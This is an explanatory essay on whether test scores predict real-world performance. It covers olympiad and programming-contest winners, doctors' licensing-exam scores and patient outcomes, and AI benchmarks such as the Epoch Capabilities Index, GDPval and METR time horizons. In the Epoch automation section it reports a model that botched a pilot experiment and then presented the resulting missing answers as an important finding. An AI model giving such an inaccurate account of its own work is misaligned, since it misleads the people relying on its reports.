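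Most medallists don't become academic mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the 2,272 medallists in their sample and found 24% working in university mathematics, 13% in other academic fields and 18% in industry. The remaining 46% or so had no online profile. Many of these people presumably chose other careers and did well in them, so the figures don't mean the contest misjudged their ability.

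The appeal of other careers also changes over time. An informal count, *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, finds that the share of gold medallists who take doctorates has been falling by about 1 percent a year for 15 years. Its author guesses that jobs in technology and finance are drawing them away. If so, an olympiad score could become a worse predictor of a research career even if neither the contest nor the contestants' ability changes.

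### Google's contest winners

The best-known claim about programming contests and job performance comes from Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google. In a talk that circulated in 2015, he said Google had used machine learning to find which employee traits predicted good performance. He was surprised that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". Norvig suggested that winners were used to solving a problem quickly and moving on, whereas people did better at the job if they took their time and made sure things were right.

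In 2021 a competitive programmer who blogs as Arpa was still using the remark to introduce a talk titled "We're not good in our jobs?" for the ICPC World Finals.

Several people replied that Google's hiring could have produced the result through the selection effect described in the previous section. *Berksons paradox* (2015) illustrates the effect with a university that admits applicants based on the sum of their contest and job scores. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) simulated a company whose applicants' contest skill and real ability were slightly positively correlated. The correlation among employees stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the company hired perfectly, but turned negative when it gave contests too much weight. The post recommended giving contests less weight without ignoring them.

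Google does seem to have given contests a lot of weight. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalls getting an internship there in the early 2000s after one phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, Google's own programming contest. Furrow later led engineering for Code Jam and so had a reason to defend contests, but the post also describes problems with the study that are unrelated to hiring. By this account, the model recorded only whether someone had competed, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had done badly in an easy regional round. The study therefore could not have shown anything about winners in particular.

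Furrow also argues that a single feature's score in the model meant little by itself. In a system that predicted clicks on advertisements, the feature "user and advertiser both in Germany" lowered the predicted chance of a click, but another feature, such as a German word in the advertisement, may already have raised it by more. Similarly, a negative score for contests might only have offset a positive score for a trait that contestants tended to share. Furrow relied partly on old memories and hearsay, particularly for the story that senior engineers criticised the study so heavily that Google shut the project down.

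Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set, but "after gathering more data, the correlation went away". He concluded that if you collect data on many rare events, some will show a false correlation, and people will make up a story to explain it. A team that tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to look important. Contest winners are rare even at Google, so a few unusual people could easily have skewed the result.

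The withdrawal also removes the need for the selection-effect explanation, because the negative correlation it was meant to explain probably wasn't there. The statistics behind the explanation are still sound, and selection could well have distorted Google's data. The withdrawal also doesn't show that contest skill is irrelevant to programming jobs. Norvig gave no sample sizes or correlations, and if Google selected partly on contest results, the correlation could be near zero among its employees but clearly positive among applicants.

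### Getting hired and doing the job

In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion about programming contests. They collected the records of 625 users of Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates contestants, and trained a model to sort the users into four groups: those who need more practice, those suited to entry-level jobs, those suited to mid-level jobs, and those ready for top technology companies. The model's inputs included each user's best rating, the number of contests entered and the difficulty of the problems solved. It sorted 88.8% of the users it was tested on correctly.

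That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 53% of the users are in the entry-level group and a program that always gave that answer would be right about half the time. More seriously, Akib and colleagues don't explain who assigned the "publicly available job status labels" they linked to accounts, or how. The labels "needs further practice" and "ready for top tech companies" are judgements about skill rather than job statuses. If anyone used contest ratings to make those judgements, the model was partly predicting ratings from ratings.

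The results also contain an arithmetical error. Akib and colleagues report a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 score of 0.68 for the weakest of the three models they tried. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than both if all three come from the same calculation.

Even with careful labels, the study would show who gets hired rather than who does good work. Technology companies often interview programmers using short algorithm puzzles that closely resemble contest problems, so a strong contestant should do well in the interview whether or not the skill matters afterwards. To learn about job performance, researchers would need a later measure, such as reviews by colleagues or the number of faults in someone's code, and ideally they would compare people who had passed the same interview.

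Capture-the-flag players are harder to follow than olympiad contestants. They mostly compete in teams and often use nicknames, so a result is hard to connect with one person's later career.

Research on hiring tests gives a sense of how well any short test can predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of this research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The average correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. It was 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability.

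Earlier reviews had put most of these figures at around 0.5. Sackett and colleagues argue that those reviews overcorrected for range restriction. Many of the original studies tested existing employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores and needed little correction.

With a measure that correlates at 0.42 with job performance, you would pick the better performer from a random pair about 64 times in 100. With a work sample you would be right about 61 times, even though applicants do part of the actual job. A programming contest that correlated at 0.3 with job performance would therefore be about as useful as many tests employers already rely on.

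## Following doctors from their exams to their patients

Medicine has unusually good evidence on whether exam scores predict good work. Most of a country's doctors take the same exams, and hospitals, insurers and regulators record what happens to their patients. Researchers can link the scores to these records to see whether doctors who scored higher have fewer patient deaths, prescribe more sensibly or attract fewer complaints.

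### Deaths in Pennsylvania

In 2014 John Norcini and three colleagues linked patient deaths in Pennsylvania to the scores of doctors trained abroad on Step 2 of the US licensing exam. Patients' risk of dying was about 4% lower for each standard deviation increase in their doctor's score. The deaths came about ten years after the exam, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*. That British study found a similar link between postgraduate exams and disciplinary action.

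Norcini and another team published a larger study online in 2023 and in print in 2024. It covered 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019, in which 1,765 family doctors and general internists treated patients for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. The researchers averaged each doctor's scores on the three Steps. An average one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.5% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital. (Odds are deaths divided by survivals, which is nearly the same as the risk when few patients die.) Patients of higher-scoring doctors also went home sooner, but by less than two hours per standard deviation.

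Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed these records to separate the influence of doctors from that of hospitals. They kept one stay for each of 150,907 patients, 2.7% of whom died in hospital. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. The rest came from differences among patients and from chance. Patients whose doctors scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of death, with a margin of error from 1% to 11%.

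These results give a rough estimate of the correlation between doctors' exam scores and their patients' survival. On the model's log-odds scale, doctors' patient death rates have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and one standard deviation of exam score shifts them by about 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.45 gives a correlation of about 0.13. In a random pair of doctors, the one with the higher score would have the better underlying survival record about 54 times in 100. As Abulela and colleagues point out, people who never passed the exam could not get a licence and are missing from the data, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

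### Doctors in the same hospital

The strongest of these studies compares doctors who work in the same hospital. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. (Medical Xpress (2024) misreported the number as nearly 70,000.) The doctors had finished residency between 2016 and 2018 and taken the certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). The study covered 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. The patients' median age was 79.

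Patients were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days if their doctor had scored in the top quarter on the exam rather than the bottom quarter (confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were 9.3% less likely to be back in hospital within seven days, though that difference disappeared by 30 days.

Overall, 35 in every 1,000 patients died within seven days. An 8% relative difference therefore means about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients under top-quarter doctors than under bottom-quarter ones, with a margin of error from about one to about five. By 30 days, 88 in every 1,000 had died and the relative difference had fallen to 3.5%, which is still about three deaths per 1,000.

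A difference this small is little help in choosing a doctor. The average doctor in the study handled 66 of these hospitalisations, and two or three of those patients would normally die within a week. With a top-quarter doctor instead of a bottom-quarter one, there would be about 0.2 fewer deaths among the 66. But the difference adds up across a health system. If bottom-quarter doctors handled a quarter of the hospitalisations, and their patients had died at the top quarter's rate, about 320 fewer patients would have died.

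### Supervisors' ratings

Gray and colleagues also looked at the "milestone" ratings that supervisors give doctors during residency, which did not predict any of the outcomes they measured. Patients of doctors with a high overall rating were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with a low one, but the margin of error ranged from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely.

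This is surprising, since supervisors watch a trainee work for years and an exam takes a day. Part of the reason may be that hospitals rate trainees by different standards. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* found that some training programmes rate their residents' medical knowledge much lower than expected from the residents' exam scores. If one programme is strict and another generous, a national comparison of their ratings is a poor measure of the doctors.

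Milestone ratings were better predictors in other studies. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* found that surgeons' ratings predicted their patients' outcomes early in the surgeons' careers. In *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, ratings of professionalism and communication predicted what patients said about their doctors a year later. Even if ratings can't identify which hospitalists learned most from their training, the training may still have made all of them much safer.

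### Prescriptions, screening and complaints in Canada

Few of a family doctor's patients die in a given week, so Canadian researchers looked at everyday care rather than deaths. The journal CMAJ reported that in an early study of 614 doctors, led by the epidemiologist Robyn Tamblyn, those with higher exam scores referred more patients to specialists, prescribed fewer unsuitable drugs to elderly patients and sent more women for breast screening. If the lowest scorers had referred patients as often as the highest scorers, about 3,000 more patients would have seen a specialist.

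Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2002), in *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care*, then followed 912 Quebec family doctors and their 3.4 million patients. For each standard deviation higher that doctors scored on the licensing exam, their patients had about 17 more screening mammograms per 1,000 patients a year. Doctors who knew more about drugs also wrote about 12% fewer prescriptions that the patient's condition ruled out, although the margin of error just included no difference. The links lasted for the four to seven years of the study.

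*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec and tracked complaints against them. About 17% had at least one complaint that the regulator upheld in their first 2 to 12 years of practice. The doctors had taken a written exam and a practical one, in which examiners watched them interact with actors playing patients, so the study could compare different kinds of question.

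| Part of the exam | What candidates do | Upheld complaints when the score is two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision-making (written) | Answer questions on the critical steps in 36 to 40 cases | 51% more |
| Communication (practical) | Talk to an actor about, for example, refusing treatment | 38% more |
| Multiple choice (written) | Answer about 450 questions on medical knowledge | 25% more |
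| Problem-solving (practical) | Write down a diagnosis and plan after seeing the actor | No clear difference |
| Data acquisition (practical) | Take a history and examine the actor | No clear difference |

Of the three parts of the exam that predicted complaints, multiple choice had the weakest link, even though its scores were by far the most consistent. Random error weakens correlations, and longer tests reduce it, so the other two parts would probably have predicted complaints even better if they had been longer. One of those parts, communication, was almost unrelated to multiple-choice performance, with a correlation of 0.10, so a doctor's multiple-choice score is a poor guide to communication skill.

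The exam may be better at finding weak communicators than at ranking good ones. Doctors who scored in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, while those in the next three quarters had 2.9, 2.7 and 2.5. But a statistical test could not rule out a steady decline in complaints as scores rose.

Results were patchier when the team tested more outcomes. In *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2009) tested twelve, and the overall written score predicted six. Patients of doctors who scored well on decision-making made fewer emergency visits for asthma, but no exam score predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective drugs for high blood pressure. Male doctors with higher written scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat, while female doctors showed the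 opposite trend. About 30 of the 105 comparisons between a score and an outcome passed the usual 5% test of significance, too many to explain by chance alone, which would produce about five on average. But quoting only the best few would give a misleading picture of what the exam predicts.

A high score doesn't guarantee good care either. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of practising doctors who had retaken their certification exam. Those in the top quarter were 17% more likely to give diabetic patients all three recommended checks, but even doctors who scored above 600 gave all three checks only 40% of the time.

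### Objections

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post on the second Pennsylvania study, raises most of the serious objections to this research, including that high scorers may work in better hospitals. Abulela and colleagues' model gives each hospital its own death rate, but it measures each doctor's score against the average for the whole sample, so its estimate still mixes comparisons within hospitals with comparisons between hospitals.

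Gray and colleagues' design handles this much better, because a good hospital helps its high and low scorers alike. Their estimate is also smaller, at roughly half the Pennsylvania figure. The averages of the top and bottom quarters of a bell curve are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so an 8% difference is a little over 3% per standard deviation. The exams and outcomes differ and the margins of error overlap, but some of the Pennsylvania effect may well have come from the hospitals.

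Differences between doctors' patients are harder to rule out. Gray and colleagues adjusted for patients' recorded characteristics, and hospitalists mostly treat whoever arrives on their shift. A hospital could still send its sickest patients to the doctors it trusts most, which would hide part of the benefit of a high score. It could also give new doctors with low scores the least popular shifts, which would exaggerate the benefit.

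The Sheriff of Sodium sees a fundamental problem in crediting one doctor with a result that also depends on nurses, specialists, radiologists and night staff. Team care does make the data noisier, but noise usually weakens a correlation. Doctors in the same hospital also share many of the same colleagues, so it's hard to see how teamwork alone would make high scorers look better. Some of the benefit may even come through the team, since doctors in the top quarter of scores asked for 2.4% more specialist consultations.

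Exam bodies were closely involved in all the main studies. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the licensing exam, employed some of the researchers on the second Pennsylvania study and paid for it from candidates' fees. Several of Gray's co-authors worked for ABIM, and the Medical Council of Canada helped to fund the complaints study. The Sheriff of Sodium stresses that such ties needn't involve misconduct. Researchers have to make many choices about how to analyse such data, and in one experiment 29 teams given the same data on football referees got 29 different results. Outsiders can't check whether other choices would have changed the Pennsylvania result, because they don't have the scores. ABIM also has an interest in a finding that its exam predicts deaths while supervisors' ratings don't. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer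 Deaths* (2024) said readers could "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, which is a strong claim to base on a difference of three deaths in 1,000.

High scores also help doctors get into better residency programmes, so the better training might be what saves patients. Comparing doctors within a hospital doesn't rule this out, because it matches them on where they work now, not where they trained. It therefore leaves open whether the knowledge in the exam would be enough by itself.

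In an experiment described in *Returns to physician human capital* (Doyle, Ewer and Wagner, 2010), a hospital for US military veterans randomly assigned nearly 30,000 patients to teams from one of two medical schools, which shared the same facilities. One school ranked much higher, based partly on statistics from the American Board of Internal Medicine. Its patients' stays cost 10% to 25% less, largely because its doctors ordered fewer tests and did so sooner. However, J-PAL's *Returns to Physician Human Capital in the United States* reports no effect on deaths or readmissions.

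This result is consistent with Gray and colleagues' finding. The experiment compared two institutions rather than individual scores, and it was too small to detect the difference they found of three deaths per 1,000. With 15,000 patients in each group and a death rate of 3.5%, the margin of error would be about four deaths per 1,000 either way. The experiment does rule out that a more prestigious medical team makes a large difference to survival.

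### The training that every doctor had

All the doctors in these studies had finished medical school and then trained under supervision in hospitals or clinics. The hospitalists had spent years in residency, where senior doctors could catch their mistakes, before they took the ABIM exam. The studies therefore show only that, among fully trained doctors, those with higher scores have slightly better results. None of the studies included anyone who had passed the exam without the training, so they can't show how safely such a person would treat patients.

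Statistics can't fill this gap, because the correction for range restriction works only if the people studied still vary in the trait used to select them, and here everybody had the training. The score might matter more in people without training, because nobody has taught them to work around what they don't know, or it might matter less, because knowing the right treatment doesn't help someone who can't tell that a patient is getting worse.

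The small difference between the top and bottom quarters is a reason for caution in applying these results to AI models. Bottom-quarter doctors knew much less, as measured by the exam, yet they lost only about three more patients in every 1,000. Some patients would have lived or died under any doctor. For the rest, much of the protection may have come from things both groups had, such as their training and the colleagues around them. Licensing boards also require supervised training. An AI model with a top-quarter score has met only the exam requirement, so we can't use the death rates of top-quarter doctors to predict how its patients would fare.

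## Do models that score well on tests also do well at work?

Researchers can study AI models much as they study doctors or olympiad contestants, by treating the models as a population and checking whether high scorers on one test also do well elsewhere. Hundreds of models have taken the same tests, and researchers don't have to wait ten years to measure how they perform on other work. But models are less independent than people are. Most of the leading ones come from a few companies that use similar methods and data, and a company's new model is usually an improved version of its last one.

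### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, merges many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would not work, because few models have taken every benchmark, and one that separated the models of 2023 is often too easy for those of 2026. Epoch borrows instead from item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

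score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. Models with capabilities of 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%, so each ten-point increase in capability adds less to the score than the one before. The method can also compare two models that never took the same benchmark, if other models took both of theirs.

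The formula would fit equally well on a stretched or shifted scale, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them and doesn't correspond to any amount of work. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

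### Why scores rise together

A single number summarizes a model's ability well only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved traits that could explain the correlations among many tests. Psychologists have long found one such trait, general intelligence, in people's scores on mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for its equivalent in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found that the scores were positively correlated and identified a strong general factor, which tended to be higher in models with more parameters. Desai and colleagues similarly found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same order.

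A common factor can also come from progress over time rather than from a mental ability. Suppose skill at mathematics and skill at software are unrelated, but companies improve both by 14 points a year. Individual models scatter independently around each trend, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among models released evenly over three years, the trend alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the two skills correlate at 12²/(12² + 3²), or 0.94. Among models released in the same three months, the trend produces a standard deviation of only about 1 point, and the correlation is 1²/(1² + 3²), or 0.1. Someone choosing between this month's models needs the correlation among models released at about the same time, which can be much lower than one calculated across several years.

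Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, can have the same effect. Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model in September 2024. On Epoch's scale, they score 87 (0.5 billion parameters), 102 (1.5 billion), 107 (3 billion), 113 (7 billion), 116 (14 billion) and 119 (32 billion). Alibaba trained all six in much the same way, so most of the difference probably comes from their size and the extra compute it requires. A larger model learns more facts, languages and programming habits at once, and its scores on quite different tests rise together.

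Newer and larger models may well be better at work for the same reasons. A benchmark can therefore correlate strongly with useful work even if it tests none of the skills the work needs. The link can weaken when companies concentrate on some skills more than others, and there are signs that they do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have focused their training. It finds no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models worked without tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

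### Ahead in mathematics, behind in software

A model with a higher overall score can still be weaker in a particular subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. When Lee scored two subjects separately, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, Astra's overall lead was worth about seven weeks and its software deficit about eleven. A company that used the overall score to choose between them for a coding assistant would have picked the one with the weaker software results.

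Gaps this small are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% ranges for the best models of summer 2026 extend about three points either way, and scores change as new results come in. By 23 October, Astra had moved up to 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, while Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A few new benchmark results could have changed the order of these top five models.

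Even within office work, one model can be better than another at some parts and worse at others. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, put Astra about 90 Elo points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long knowledge-work tasks. A 90-point lead means winning about 63 comparisons in 100. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but Sol still led every model on presentation.

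The index also leaves out how long the work takes. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. For many employers, the time saved would matter more than the seven extra points.

### Epoch's own jobs

Researchers have started to test models on real work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand some of his own tasks to models in early 2026, and the models failed all of them.

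Epoch expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the information a new employee would, and got one attempt at each task without human help.

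*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how the models scored on a rubric listing the qualities Epoch would expect from an employee's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the items. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The failures mostly involved judgement. While running a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

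A model's work can meet two-thirds of the requirements on average and still almost never be good enough. Suppose a task has ten requirements, the work is usable only if it meets all of them, and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others. The model will succeed about once in 75 attempts. At 90% per requirement it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent or equally important, but the arithmetic shows how models' scores can rise for years while almost nothing they produce is usable, and their work can then become acceptable quite quickly.

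Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score, so 65% probably understates how well the models would have done on the original set. Human employees also have drafts sent back, and eleven tasks from one small organisation are a narrow sample.

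In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two stronger models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had scored Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, five points above the October leaders, and GPT-6.2 Astra about the same. Five points is roughly four months of progress at the usual rate, but it wasn't enough to produce a model that could take over the work.

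### Other samples of professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's work on each task with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.2 did so in 71%.

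Results on the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025, were very different. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields that clients had already paid freelancers to do, and it counts a project as automated only if the result would be acceptable as commissioned work. The best AI agent, Manus, completed six projects (2.5%). Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the index, reports that the freelancers had earned $143,991 in total and that Manus would have earned $1,720. That is 1.2% of the total, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects. GPT-5 completed four projects (1.7%), and a difference of two projects is hardly enough to show which of the two was better.

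The two tests came out within about a month of each other and both used real professional work, but models nearly matched experts on one and failed almost everything on the other. Differences in the tasks explain part of the gap. A GDPval task comes with detailed instructions and any files it needs, and usually asks for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects in the other test can involve animation, architecture or a working game. The standards also differ, since a model can win a GDPval comparison with flawed work if the human's version is no better. Neither result is a good guide to the models of late 2026, since GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, 24 points below Fable 5.2.

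The analysis firm SemiAnalysis launched a harder test, GDPx, on 1 November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where such models will matter most. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 such fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. The best model at launch, Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%.

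| Test | Work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | At least as good as a professional's version | 48% in September 2025; 71% in December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Acceptable as commissioned work | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from one research group | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% in October 2026, with no output acceptable as it stood |
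| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Full marks required in some fields, partial credit in others | 19.3% in November 2026 |

SemiAnalysis chose difficult tasks so that the test would still separate future models, so a score of 19.3% doesn't mean that Astra can do a fifth of the work in those fields. The scores also count refusals as failures, and Astra and Fable have safety filters that block some requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute partly to its rivals' refusals. Counting refusals as failures is fair for deciding which model a biologist should use today, but it underestimates what the filtered models can do.

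### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports results in hours instead of percentages. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline to find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

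AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the work would take a person, and the model may need much less time. The figure applies only to tasks like the ones METR used, so it doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in an afternoon.

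A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. Suppose that every doubling in a task's length cuts a model's odds of success by 45%. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. These figures depend on the shape of the curve, which is hard to measure at such high success rates, but a model with a long horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks.

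Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models have improved, METR has had to keep adding longer ones. *METR Time Horizons* describes a revision in early 2026 that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year, but the newer data suggested they grew about tenfold a year. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

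Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

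Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Judgement is therefore improving too, although METR finds the trend hard to measure.

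This difference probably arises in large part because models are trained on problems that a program can mark, whereas it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Even in software, a project's maintainers might reject code that passes every automated test.

The human times behind these estimates are also uncertain. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length. For a hard task, that average may be based on only one or two people, and it ignores everyone who tried and gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the statistics to include these uncertainties. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because it increased the estimated length of hard tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons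 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

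A larger gap appears when developers measure models on their own employees' work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks its staff assign them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such figures with time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

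A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on internal work also doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach the estimated level on that work about 18 months later. Naam argues that the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October. The comparison is rough because it uses horizons predicted from the ECI rather than METR's measurements of the same models. The tasks employees hand over may also differ from METR's in ways besides messiness. Still, a factor of 33 is much larger than the errors in human timing that ErnestScribbler considered.

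### The right order at the wrong level

Many people think benchmarks rank models correctly for work but exaggerate how much work they can do. The claim about ranking holds up well for large differences between models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the best closed ones, and Epoch found that they struggled even with its well-defined tasks. In November, the top two models on the ECI were also the top two on GDPx. Models that scored higher than those of early 2026 later mastered a task that Epoch now partly automates.

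Small differences in test scores are much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI in October, but the two tied on Epoch's own work. In September, Artificial Analysis scored the open-weight model GLM-5.3 at 62% on a test of business workflows and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, although open-weight models usually rank lower. Scores for a single subject may be more useful. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx overall but was poor at software engineering, the same weakness Lee had found in its predecessor's benchmark scores.

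It is harder to say whether benchmarks overstate what models can do, because that depends on how someone interprets a score. An ECI of 174 isn't an estimate of performance at work, but a time horizon of 27 hours sounds like one. The results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch all suggest that 27 hours would be too optimistic for an ordinary office job done without help. Some job-based tests, however, are too pessimistic. Epoch allowed one attempt and no questions to a colleague, and GDPx counts a blocked request as a failure. No fixed discount will turn a benchmark score into a share of work done, because the gap depends on the kind of work, how reliable it has to be and whether anyone will check it.

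An employer with ten models to choose from could reasonably use the ECI to discard the weakest seven. The employer would then have to try the other three on its own work to find out which is best and whether any of them is good enough.

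## Programming contests and software engineering

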